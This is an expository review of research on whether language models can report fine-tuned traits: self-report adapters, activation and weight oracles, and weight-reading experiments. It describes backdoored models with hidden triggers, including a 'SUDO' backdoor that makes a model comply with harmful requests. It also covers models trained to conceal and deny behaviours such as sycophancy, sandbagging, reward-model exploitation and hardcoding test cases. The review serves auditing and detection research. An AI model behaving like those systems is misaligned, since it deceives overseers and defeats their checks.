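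Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about activations given to it as input. They tested it on 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word using data that were 90% ordinary chat. Given activations from prompts that tried and failed to extract the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle worked without subtracting the original model's activations, and it had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But it had trained on the original model's activations, so its weights in effect already contained the baseline.

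A fine-tuned model's later layers also receive only the sum h + α*b*, so they cannot subtract h to isolate α*b*. Gemma still answered "risk". Its later layers had been trained without the vector, so they could respond to it much as they would to a text about risk.

A trait from pretraining may not have this advantage. If a constant push exists while the later layers are still developing, training can adjust them to it, as it would to an ordinary bias, and they may come to treat it as the baseline. The push would then remain in the activations without leading the model to say anything about risk. One could test this with models like those of Tice and colleagues, who varied the text about AI in the pretraining data. The models would need to start from the same random weights and stay similar enough for their activations to be comparable.

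## Behaviours that are dormant when the question is asked

One fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B brings up basketball only when the prompt contains "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three digits. If a user writes "Your SEP code is 432123. Are LLMs smart?", it compares language models to star players on an NBA team. If the code begins with other digits, or there is no code, it answers much as the original model would.

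The question "What topic were you trained on?" contains no code, so the behaviour is dormant when the model has to describe it. Simulating its answer to an ordinary question would give an ordinary answer, and nothing in its training data describes the model as a basketball fan. A constant shift in the activations could still reveal the topic, but training discouraged this. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained this model and thousands like it on examples with the right code, a wrong code or no code. With the right code, the model learned to imitate answers by a fan of the topic. With a wrong code or none, training penalised any difference between its output probabilities and the original model's, and the examples without a code counted five times as much as the others. A constant shift towards basketball would have increased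 this penalty unless it was too weak to affect the output.

### One adapter for thousands of models

To get such models to name their topics, Goel and colleagues trained a self-report adapter, a single LoRA adapter that works on many fine-tuned copies of the same model. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of a model with weights θ₀, giving each a known behaviour. Copy *i* then has weights θ₀ + Δθᵢ.
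2. Write down the correct answer yᵢ to a question *q* about that behaviour, such as "the NBA".
3. Add the same adapter φ to every copy, and train only φ to make the correct answers more probable.

The loss is

L(φ) = average over *i* of −log p(yᵢ | *q*; θ₀ + Δθᵢ + φ)

The original weights, the question and φ are the same for every copy, so the answers can differ only because of Δθᵢ. Testing φ on copies held out of its training, with their own topics, is therefore a population test with φ as the decoder. Unlike an ordinary decoder, which only reads activations, φ also changes them, and so changes the input to the fine-tuned matrices.

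Because the order of addition makes no difference, the combined network can be seen either as a fine-tuned model that has gained the ability to describe itself or as an interpreter, θ₀ + φ, into which an auditor inserts a weight change to get a description of it. Goel and colleagues accept both views. On the second view, "self-report" is a loose term for the result, but information about the weights still reaches the output through an ordinary forward pass.

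### The topic without the trigger

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tunes with rank-1 adapters, each with its own topic and a random code. They trained φ on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (barely related to the topic) to 5 (practically the same). The answer "Jazz Education" scored 3 for a model trained on jazz documentaries.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B |
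|---|---|---|
| Ask for the topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Guess from answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Ask for the topic, with the trigger | 3.28 | 4.09 |
| Guess from 20 answers, with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Ask for the topic, with φ and no trigger | 4.76 | 4.82 |

With φ, a model that has not seen its trigger provides as much information as 20 answers from a model that has. An agent based on GPT-5.1 could question both the fine-tuned model and the original, but it did poorly without the trigger, even with 100 queries to Qwen3-4B.

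The adapter did not depend on the form of the code. It scored 4.66 on models whose trigger was an invisible character at the start of the prompt, and 4.58 when the character could be anywhere. It also worked on higher-rank LoRA fine-tunes. On fully fine-tuned models, the score stayed high for Gemma (4.58) but fell to 2.75 for Qwen.

An adapter's performance depended on the kind of behaviour it was trained to describe. In a second task, each model learned from 100 invented news stories that shared a headline but never stated it, and a new adapter had to produce the headline. With Qwen3-4B, this adapter scored 4.22 on headlines but only 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as using no adapter. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small and uniform training sets. Each adapter seems to have learned to translate one family of weight changes into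 one kind of answer, rather than to describe the effects of fine-tuning in general.

### Why the trigger is harder to report

Goel and colleagues then trained φ on the same fine-tunes to give the first three digits of the code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test codes right in any of five models. Random guessing would be right about once in a thousand tries, so an adapter that had learned nothing about the codes would probably also fail all 500 times.

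They compare the problem to a short program built on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. Computing the string is easy, but for a good hash function, no known method of recovering the text from the string is much better than trying inputs. The program outputs "yes" if the hash of its input equals a stored value, and otherwise "no". Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes outputs "yes", but not which input produces that output. In the same way, a fine-tuned model may contain one circuit that detects the trigger and another that produces the behaviour. The model only has to activate some version of the second circuit to report the behaviour, but to report the trigger it has to work out which input would activate the first.

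Goel and colleagues call this partly speculation, and the analogy is imperfect. There are only 1,000 possible three-digit openings, so an auditor could try them all, but running a forward pass with no code in the prompt doesn't test any of them.

A rank-1 adapter with row *a* and column *b* adds (*a*·x)*b*, which suggests a related reason. In the earlier two-by-two example, *a* was (0, 1) and *b* was (5, −7), so the input (1, 1) made the adapter add (5, −7). It would have added the same vector if *a* had been (1, 0) or (½, ½). Whenever *a*·x is nonzero, the full direction of *b* enters the activations, but *a* contributes only a single number. If the behaviour depends mainly on the columns and the trigger mainly on the rows, one pass exposes far more about the behaviour than about the trigger. This is a simplification, because a real fine-tune spreads both over many matrices.

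Another explanation is that the trigger appears in the prompt, not in the completion, so the model is never trained to produce it. Language models trained that A leads to B often can't output A when asked what leads to B, a failure called the reversal curse. This probably explains why models don't report their triggers by default. It explains Goel and colleagues' result less well, because they gave φ 4,660 examples of exactly the answer they wanted.

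Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, got models to name their triggers by adding a search. They planted five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". The training data also included reversed examples, in which the model saw a response and had to produce the prompt, including the trigger. With this training alone, the best of a model's five guesses at its trigger had an average overlap with the real one of at most 0.008, where 1 is an exact match.

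Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and software attached it to ten new prompts to measure how often the planted behaviour appeared. Short triggers that worked earned the highest rewards. Early in training, the model with the "SUDO" backdoor proposed phrases from the request it was given, such as "fake weight loss drug". Later it proposed "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, and finally "SUDO" alone. Across the five backdoors, the overlap rose to between 0.54 and 1.00.

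This does not contradict the result of Goel and colleagues. The candidate triggers passed through the network as input, where the detecting circuit could respond to them, and training then stored the successful ones in the weights. The model could then recall its trigger much as it would any other stored self-description. An outsider could run the same kind of search, but would need to know what the backdoor does. The search also rewards any trigger that works. For example, the model that wrote insecure code found many natural phrases with the same effect as the planted one.

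Some planted properties may be impossible to detect in practice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for certain training methods, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data.

### Concealed behaviours in a larger model

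In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Goel and colleagues to Llama 3.3 70B, with much more varied training. They built 682 fine-tunes in eight categories, including models with a trigger, models that answered certain questions correctly only when given a password, and models that played harmful roles. They trained the adapter used in most of their tests on six of the categories. A second stage trained it to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

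The main test of the self-report adapter was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests. The models' makers had trained them to deny these behaviours. An investigating agent talked to each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. When the agent could use the adapter, at least one guess was correct 59% of the time. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best other tool that reads a model's internals reached 44%. The adapter itself gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Many of the behaviours need no special trigger, so these figures are mostly evidence about concealment rather than dormancy.

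Shenoy and colleagues trained similar adapters on Qwen3 models and tested them on held-out fine-tunes of familiar kinds. The share of correct descriptions rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. More varied training also helped on familiar kinds of behaviour, but transfer to AuditBench remained difficult. Going from one training category to five raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct descriptions there only from 1.9% to 10.0%, and two more categories brought no further gain.

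Three further tests show what these reports leave out. The first used nine models that behaved normally in plain English but answered harmful requests written in a cipher, replying in the same cipher. The adapter's reports never mentioned a cipher. Another model condensed the reports into five guesses about each of the nine models, and at least one guess was marked correct 57.8% of the time, but the grading was lenient. In a published example, the guess marked correct was that the model showed "uncritical compliance with user requests", which could describe many models. The same list of guesses included a false claim about discouraging emergency care.

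The second test used two sandbaggers (models that deliberately underperform) that the UK's AI Security Institute had made for an earlier study in which ten detection methods failed. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about them, compared with 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that do not sandbag. But the reports typically described models in the adapter's training set, for example "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included". Shenoy and colleagues caution that some incidental similarity to those models could explain the higher rate.

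The third model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Over 100 questions, the adapter named 16 of the biases, including one that the model had picked up without direct training. The unmodified model named two. The adapter never stated the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from the reward model. Its training examples each described a single behaviour, so they had not taught it to look for a common purpose. As with a trigger, a purpose may also be harder to report because the model can produce all 52 behaviours without putting the purpose into words.

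### Behaviours already in the base model

A self-report adapter learns from differences between fine-tunes. If every copy has the same behaviour, the loss doesn't train the adapter to report it, so the original model's traits are hard for it to report. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by starting from two AuditBench models. One gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the other faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. They fine-tuned copies of each with other behaviours and trained an adapter to report only those. When they applied the adapter to its starting model, 8% and 10% of answers described the original behaviour. The rates were 22% and 26% when the behaviour was instead added by fine-tuning after the adapter had been trained.

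Neither model had admitted its behaviour under direct questioning, so 8% is more than one might expect. A better baseline than zero, though, would be how often the same adapter describes, say, hardcoded test cases in a model that doesn't hardcode them. The adapters have a high false-positive rate, and many of their reports on an ordinary base model describe behaviours from the training set. Accidental matches are less likely here, since the adapters had not trained on behaviours like these two. Still, an auditor who received such a report about an ordinary model would have little reason to believe it without checking.

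### Adapters made for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared Shenoy and colleagues' approach with their own on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. Their own method trains a separate adapter for each model and needs that model's fine-tuning data. They find the behaviour's direction by comparing average activations on the fine-tuning prompts with those on neutral prompts, then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. A second term in the loss keeps the answers in coherent English. Without it, a model that had learned to switch to French might answer in French.

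They counted a question as a success if at least one of five answers described the behaviour. Their adapters succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the shared adapter released by Shenoy and colleagues. Their adapters falsely claimed some other behaviour in 29% of their answers, and the shared adapter did so in 59%. The shared adapter's success rate varied widely between models. It succeeded on every question about a model that adds French phrases when the prompt contains some French, but on none about a model that switches entirely to French after a rare marker. Retraining the first model on the same behaviour with different LoRA settings reduced the shared adapter's success rate from 100% to 10%.

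A report can be useful even to an auditor who has the fine-tuning data. One model was trained only on wrong trivia answers but went on to give false answers more widely, and it reported, "I tend to say things that are not true." The reports also depended on what the model had learned so far. For the model that switched to French, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters at five points during its fine-tuning. The success rate was at most 8% while the model's response to the trigger was absent or weak, and above 50% once the model responded reliably.

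Neither method recovered triggers. Both often named the right behaviour but gave a made-up trigger for it, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish". The scoring in this comparison and the grading instructions used by Shenoy and colleagues don't require the trigger to be right, so a high score shows that the model can name its behaviour but not that it can say when the behaviour occurs.

### A leak, or a behaviour set off by the adapter?

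There are two main explanations for how the topic gets into the answer when the trigger is absent. For a rank-1 fine-tune with row *aᵢ* and column *bᵢ*, one can write them in the same formula. Suppose φ, acting in earlier layers, changes the vector that reaches a fine-tuned matrix from x to x + *u*. The fine-tune then adds

(*aᵢ*·x)*bᵢ* + (*aᵢ*·*u*)*bᵢ*

The first explanation is that *aᵢ*·x is already nonzero without the trigger. The behaviour's direction is present in the activations, too weakly to change the output, and φ enables later layers to describe it. The second is that *aᵢ*·x is close to zero and φ supplies a *u* that makes the fine-tune respond. The adapter would then trigger a variant of the behaviour, and the model would describe what had just become active.

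There is some evidence that leaks occur. Without any adapter, one version of the model that switched to French described this behaviour in response to 27 of 100 questions. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, found subtler signs in 213 fine-tunes from a public repository. Most had nothing to do with safety, but some had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests as a side effect. The researchers asked each model how its safety had changed for a given kind of harm, and fitted classifiers to its activations on that question, which contained no harmful request. For new fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, the best classifier sorted the changes into safer, unchanged and riskier with an F1 score of 61, compared with 26 for always choosing the most common label. This score measures accuracy, giving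 each label equal importance. The classifiers often did as well as self-report adapters, though they could not write a description. But nobody had trained these models to keep their changes dormant, so a leak is less surprising than in the models with codes.

Shenoy and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation, in which the adapter brings out information already available. They cite two experiments on Qwen3-14B. In the first, they replaced the adapter with a single vector added at layer 20, and the rate of correct descriptions rose to 2.38 times its original level. The vector was the same for every model, so it could not contain any of the answers. In the second, they used the logit lens on a model that adds safety warnings to every sentence. Without the adapter, words related to hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last layers. With the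 adapter, they lasted long enough to affect the answer.

Neither experiment rules out the second explanation. The model with the safety warnings had no trigger, so its behaviour was never dormant. The fixed vector changes the input to every fine-tuned matrix after layer 20, so it could act as *u* and set off the behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapters show that activating the behaviour's direction can be enough to produce a report, since an adapter aligned with a random direction produced none. But the direction came from training prompts, many of which contained the trigger, so this result does not show whether an adapter can find the behaviour without the trigger.

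The results with invisible characters limit what *u* could be. An adapter that only imitated an SEP code should have failed on models with a different trigger, so *u* would have to act at a later stage, perhaps on a signal that many of the fine-tunes use between detecting their trigger and changing their answer. Goel and colleagues plotted the size of the weight changes in each layer and type of matrix. The pattern varied between fine-tunes, which suggests that φ does not read the topic from one fixed place, but the plots do not show how φ works.

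To study the final step, Yoshida and colleagues took pairs of fine-tunes that had changed in opposite directions and gave both the same question and opening, "I became slightly". They then copied activations from one to the other and measured whether this moved the next word towards "safer" or "riskier". The largest effects came from the original model's weights in late MLPs, not from the adapters' additions there. By that stage, the information had already reached the residual stream, and the original weights were turning it into a word. That information could have come from a leak or from a behaviour that the adapter had set off.

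In that study, an adapter that received the fine-tune's additions separately from the original model's output scored higher than a standard adapter on new models and new kinds of harm, averaging 41.3 against 35.3. Part of the difficulty may therefore be separating the fine-tune's faint effect from the original output, since later layers normally receive only the sum of the two.

The models that Goel and colleagues released allow a direct test. One could ask a model for its topic without φ and record what the fine-tune adds at each layer. One could then add φ and ask again, while holding the fine-tune's additions at their recorded values. If the model still named its topic, the information must have been in the activations before φ acted. If it no longer could, φ must have been triggering the behaviour being reported.

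## Giving a network its weights as data

A network that multiplies (1, 0) by W = [[2, 0], [1, 3]] gets only the first column of W, but a prompt can include all four entries, which a language model receives as tokens. The argument that a layer never receives its weights doesn't apply here, because the matrix is now the input and other weights do the multiplying. The prompt can even include differences that no input to the original network could reveal, such as doubling B and halving A in an adapter, which leaves their product unchanged.

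A model can have a network's weights without knowing what they do. To say what the network prefers, it has to work out what the network would compute on suitable inputs, or recognise a pattern in the weights that goes with the preference. It also has to ignore differences in the weights that don't affect the network's behaviour. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* points out that neurons in the same layer can swap places without changing that behaviour, provided that their weights move with them. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orderings.

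### Training a model to read weights

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B to read the weights of tiny transformers. Each transformer has one layer of width 8 and sorts sequences of four tokens into ten classes. It has about 2,000 weights, not counting the embeddings, which Qwen did not receive. The researchers converted each row of a weight matrix into one input vector for Qwen, rather than writing the numbers as text, and marked which matrix the row came from. Qwen saw new networks throughout training, so it could not memorise the answers.

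Qwen first had to learn to multiply a matrix by a vector. Its accuracy stayed near chance, 10%, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. Computing a whole MLP block in one pass proved too hard, and accuracy stayed at 45%. The block's output is h + MLP(h), and a classifier that uses h and ignores the MLP's weights scores 45.1%, so Qwen had apparently learned to ignore them too.

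Kabra and colleagues then divided the small transformer's forward pass into five multiplications. Qwen did each one in a separate pass, and ordinary code handled the remaining steps, such as normalisation and the nonlinear function. Together, they predicted the outputs of unseen transformers with 99% accuracy. The result shows that a language model can use weights it receives as input. However, the code decided what to multiply and in what order, and a calculator could have done the multiplications exactly.

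A second oracle answered fixed questions about a network, such as whether it had dead neurons. The researchers trained it on about 4,400 small transformers, some healthy and some with harmless defects, but none with a backdoor. They combined its answers into a suspicion score and tested the score on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. For backdoors with a trigger in the first position, the AUROC was 0.93. This is the chance that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. A threshold that caught 94% of the backdoors also flagged 20% of the clean networks. On a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, the AUROC fell to 0.81.

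The oracle could detect a backdoor without the trigger, which is an advantage over asking a model about itself while its backdoor is inactive. But it did not identify the trigger, and it probably didn't simulate the network. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate transformers lowered the AUROC on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the oracle detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than its mechanism. They have not tested the method on large models, and they expect that feeding in every matrix would take too much compute beyond a few million parameters.

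### Frontier models reading small networks

General-purpose models can interpret some networks' weights without special training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, using mostly new networks, more attempts and grading rules fixed in advance. In the tests below, neither model could run the network it was reading, but Claude could use Python to analyse the weights of the larger networks.

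| Question about the network | Number of weights | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which video game does it play? | 14,000–17,000 | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which shape does it draw? | 24,000–28,000 | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts |
| What kind of text did it learn from? (middle layers only) | 7 million | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which attention heads copy earlier text? (same networks) | 7 million | exact in all 3 networks | main head found in 15 of 15 attempts |
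| Which of two chat models is sycophantic? | 270 million each | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that some of the original results rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers. The video game test was also easier than it sounds. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) reports that the prompt labelled the inputs, for example as moving objects, and that each input corresponded to a square of the board. A few lines of code can turn the sizes of the first-layer weights into a picture from which most people could guess the game.

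Kundu's game-playing networks received the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory instead of a board. Claude correctly identified the bytes with the largest weights, then compared them with memory maps it recalled from published work. This worked for Pong and Breakout but failed in all five attempts at Ms. Pac-Man, where it recalled no matching map. When asked about training text, Claude answered "English" every time, even for networks trained on Python code and romanised Japanese. It gave this answer for the Python network despite having measured a much larger effective vocabulary there.

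Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, examined this weakness more directly. Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 in each, without using tools. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs whose ten labels normally come in a fixed order, with vehicles at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9, but Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group at its new positions but named the classes from the usual order, so it described cars and trucks as deer and horses. It also concluded that a classifier of satellite images recognised animals, taking a dark green feature that fires most on trees as evidence for "frog".

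Most of Ahmed's tests ran only once, and tracing 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for anyone. Newer models may also do better. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Downes, 2026) quotes a blogger whose tests found Claude Fable 5.2 much better than Opus 5.5. But the pattern matters for trait reports, because a model reading an assistant's weights, including its own, could measure something real and then interpret it using what it has read about AI assistants. The answer would sound as if it came entirely from the weights.

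The sycophancy test is the closest to a trait report. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models on the same questions. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat the user's suggested answer. Claude calculated from the weights how strongly each attention head would copy answer labels such as "A" or "3". It inferred that the model with stronger copying was the sycophantic one, and was right each time. Claude tried each pair twice and named the same head both times, so its six correct answers amount to little more than three independent successes. A habit of repeating labels is also unusually easy to find in attention heads, while a trait such as a preference for risk might have no such obvious mechanism.

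Models can investigate a larger network if they can also run it. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats itself until it reaches the token limit. GPT-6 Astra traced this tendency to a direction that two MLPs add to the residual stream. It removed the direction by changing 0.016% of the weights, which raised Qwen's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. With the same limit on practice runs, Claude reached 58.1% by altering the final normalisation and the scores of a few tokens, such as "Wait". A successful repair therefore doesn't show that a model has found the only cause, or even the main one.

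### A model too large for its own prompt

No one could type a large model's weights into its own prompt. Kundu measured the cost of writing weights as text at 2.63 tokens each in a compact format and 4.63 with ordinary decimals. Even in the compact format, the weights of OLMo 3 32B would take

32 billion × 2.63 ≈ 84 billion tokens

A context window of one million tokens would hold about 380,000 weights, roughly 0.001% of the model. The text format is the tighter limit, since by the earlier count the activations would have enough room after about 98,000 tokens. Kabra and colleagues' method is much more compact because it uses one input vector per row of weights. But with rows of 5,120 numbers, OLMo would still need about 6.25 million vectors, several times more than the window can hold.

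Reading the weights in 84,000 instalments would not solve the problem. The effect of a matrix in layer 20 depends on its input from earlier layers and on how later layers use its output, so a model would have to select what to keep from each instalment before processing the others that determine what is relevant. In practice, it would write code to calculate summaries, such as the sizes of matrices, their main directions and the products of matrices that act one after another. It could also write code to run the network on a thousand gambles and count the risky choices.

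Anyone else with the same file and computer could do all of this and get the same numbers. None of these experiments gave a model its own weights, so they provide no evidence that a model would interpret them better than an outsider would. Until someone shows such an advantage, a model's analysis of its own weight file is best treated like an outsider's analysis of the same file.

### Reading only what training changed

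A rank-1 adapter for a matrix of width 5,120 has 10,240 entries, which would take about 27,000 tokens to write out. This fits in a modern context window, so if the adapter is the whole basis of a trait, a prompt could hold everything that distinguishes the risk-seeking copy from the original.

Simple algebra can sometimes extract a trait from a model's weights without a language model having to read them. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) studied models that acquired preferences from data with no visible connection to them. A teacher model, told to love something such as cats or the colour teal, generated sequences of numbers. The student, a copy of the same base model, trained only on those numbers and came to favour the same thing. The base model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, and each student's update was a rank-8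 adapter on every layer.

The researchers' weight lens scores each candidate word *w* by

s(*w*) = Σₘ |τ_wᵀ ΔWₘ|²

The unit vector τ_w points in the direction that represents the word in the base model's activations. The sum covers every update ΔWₘ to a matrix that writes to the residual stream. A high score means the updates can push activations strongly along the word's direction. Calculating the score doesn't require running the student, but finding the directions requires running the base model.

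Out of 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. It ranked "kitten" first for five cat students and "turquoise" first for one teal student. In a separate test with 30 possible answers, the lens ranked the trait first for 25 students, while ranking the answers by the students' own probabilities, compared with a reference model's, put the trait first for at most 17.

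Amjith and colleagues made the same comparison with activations, using the average shift that each student's update produced. With 30 candidates, the shift was almost as informative as the weights, and the trait ranked first for 23 students. But with all 12,688 words, the trait ranked in the top ten for no student, because general words such as "awesome" scored higher. After they subtracted what other students' shifts had in common, it ranked in the top ten for 26. The trait was therefore present in the activations, but finding it among so many words required a comparison with other students, which an ordinary student cannot make during its own forward pass.

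The formula also shows what the lens leaves out. For a rank-1 update *ba*, with column *b* and row *a*, each term becomes

(τ_w·*b*)² |*a*|²

The score depends on the direction of *b* but only on the length of *a*, the part that would respond to a trigger. A hidden trigger would therefore not change the ranking. Squaring also removes the sign, so an update that pushes activations away from "risk" scores as high as one that pushes them towards it. The lens needs ΔW, so it works on a merged adapter only if the original model is available, and it cannot detect traits from pretraining.

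In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to describe updates made to the original. They added each update to the copy's own parameters rather than supplying it as input, asked a question such as what the model had just learned, and then removed the update. This resembles the self-report adapters, except that training changes the whole interpreting model. Because the update acts as part of the weights, the limits on what one prompt can reveal still apply.

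Chen and colleagues trained it on 8,592 updates that taught facts and 8,592 that changed behaviour, and mixed in empty and random updates so that it would learn to report finding nothing. They then generated 100 descriptions of each new update and counted a success if a judge model accepted at least one. The success rate was only 2% for facts and 16% for behaviours, even though 100 attempts gave vague guesses many chances to pass.

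The interpreting model rarely described the updates correctly, but they did contain usable information. It gave about 13% more probability per token to the correct description when it had the matching update than when it had a different one of the same kind. Chen and colleagues also used its gradients to find weights in the original Qwen that seemed to affect a described behaviour. Removing 0.5% of the rows they considered raised refusals of harmful requests from 57.9% to 64.1% when the description favoured safety, and lowered them to 55.4% when it favoured compliance.

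### Programs that contain their own description

Size is a practical obstacle, but there also seems to be a logical one. A complete description of a system that contains the description would have to describe the description too, and so on without end. Computer scientists know a way around this. A quine is a program that prints its own text without opening the file that contains it. Here is one in Python:

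`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The quoted part is a template for the whole line, with a gap at %r. The last instruction fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The program uses the same string as both the template and the text that fills the gap, so it doesn't need an endless series of copies.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, makes this general. Let *g* be any program with two inputs, the text of a program and a question *x*. The theorem guarantees that there is a program *e* for which

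e(x) = g(e, x) for every x

To construct it, let D(p) be the text of a program that receives *x* and runs *p* on the pair (p, x). Define q(p, x) = g(D(p), x) and choose e = D(q). Then

e(x) = q(q, x) = g(D(q), x) = g(e, x)

So *e* can use its own text as though someone had supplied it. Suppose *g* answers gambles by some fixed rule, but responds to "How often do you take risks?" by running the program it was given on 1,000 stored gambles and counting the risky choices. The resulting *e* reports its own rate on those gambles exactly. It computes the rate by running its own text on the gambles, not by inspecting the text. No method can determine from the text of every program how that program will behave on every input.

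The theorem shows that self-description involves no contradiction, but it only guarantees that a suitable *e* exists, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect that Gemma is one. A single forward pass also has a fixed number of steps, too few to simulate itself step by step a thousand times. Writing intermediate results as text removes that limit in theory, given suitable weights and unlimited space, but the model would still need a description of its weights.

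Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained networks to produce such a description. The network receives the position *i* of one of its weights and has to output that weight's value:

f(θ, i) = θᵢ for i = 1, …, N

After N passes, the network has output all N weights. One solution is a network whose weights are all zero, which correctly outputs zero for each one. Chang and Lipson found approximate solutions with nonzero weights. They encoded the positions with fixed random numbers so that the network did not have to reproduce its own input layer.

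Their result shows that a network can output its weights without receiving them as input, if it is trained to do so. This training places N conditions on N weights, which leaves little freedom for anything else. When Chang and Lipson also trained a network to classify handwritten digits, the two tasks competed, and training favoured digit classification. Training a language model to predict text imposes no such conditions. Even a perfect quine could only recite individual values, such as 0.03 for weight 7,312, which would not tell anyone whether the network tends to choose risky options.

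Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more direct solution in 1993, a network with a built-in operation for reading its own weights. Some of its outputs specify the address of a weight, and the value at that address arrives as an input at the next step. Other outputs can change the weight. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022), Irie, Schlag and colleagues replaced single addresses with vectors. Their matrix W multiplies each input to produce an ordinary output together with a key *k*, a query *q* and a number β. It then changes itself as follows:

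W_new = W + σ(β) (Wφ(q) − Wφ(k)) φ(k)ᵀ

Here φ is the softmax function, and σ keeps the size of the change between 0 and 1. If φ(k) is close to 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, Wφ(k) is close to a single column of W. This works as in the two-by-two example, except that the network now computes the input itself. The update moves what W returns for *k* towards what it returns for *q*.

A standard transformer has no operation like Schmidhuber's, and its weights stay fixed while it answers. An engineer could add such an operation, but a network with access to its weights would not automatically be able to interpret them. Irie and colleagues trained their matrix to adapt to new tasks, which did not require it to describe itself. To report its attitude to risk, a network would still need to learn which of its weights to read and what they imply about choices it is not making at the time.

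## When a trace of a trait counts as knowing it

Suppose Gemma, after training on risky gambles, answers "risk" when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety. Four claims about this answer are easy to run together:

1. What training did to the weights affects the model's activations.
2. The activations carry information about the preference.
3. The model represents the preference as its own.
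4. The report depends on that representation.

An effect on the activations is the easiest kind of evidence to establish and the least informative, because nearly any change to the weights would produce one. The adapter that Wang and colleagues trained did change the activations, but so would a change that only made the model misspell one word.

The answers show that the activations carry information about the preference. The adapters did not change the unembedding matrix, so two copies given the same question can answer differently only if their last vectors differ. If copies trained on risky choices reliably answer "risk" and copies trained on safe choices reliably answer "safety", the original unembedding matrix works as a fixed decoder of the preference.

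It is harder to show that the model represents the preference as its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added vector activates a concept of risk that Gemma already had. A passage about skydivers might activate the same concept without showing that the model likes risk. A representation of the preference would have to connect risk with the model. The questions about risk that Bozoukov and colleagues list are all about "you", so they cannot distinguish a vector that makes this connection from one that merely makes risk more prominent. The second kind of vector might also lead the model to describe a cautious pensioner as a gambler.

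Adding the vector to an otherwise unchanged Gemma was enough to produce the report, so the report depends on the vector. But the experiments don't show whether the vector works through a representation of the model's own preference.

### Rival standards for introspection

Researchers disagree about what conditions a self-report must meet to count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a deliberately "lightweight" standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

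Their main example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. They prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the output described elephants as the largest land animals on Earth and gave the answer "low". At a high temperature, it included the phrases "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and gave the answer "high". The answer meets their definition because the temperature affected it through the sentence. Another Gemini model's account of how it had written a poem does not meet the definition. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which suggests an imitation of how people describe writing.

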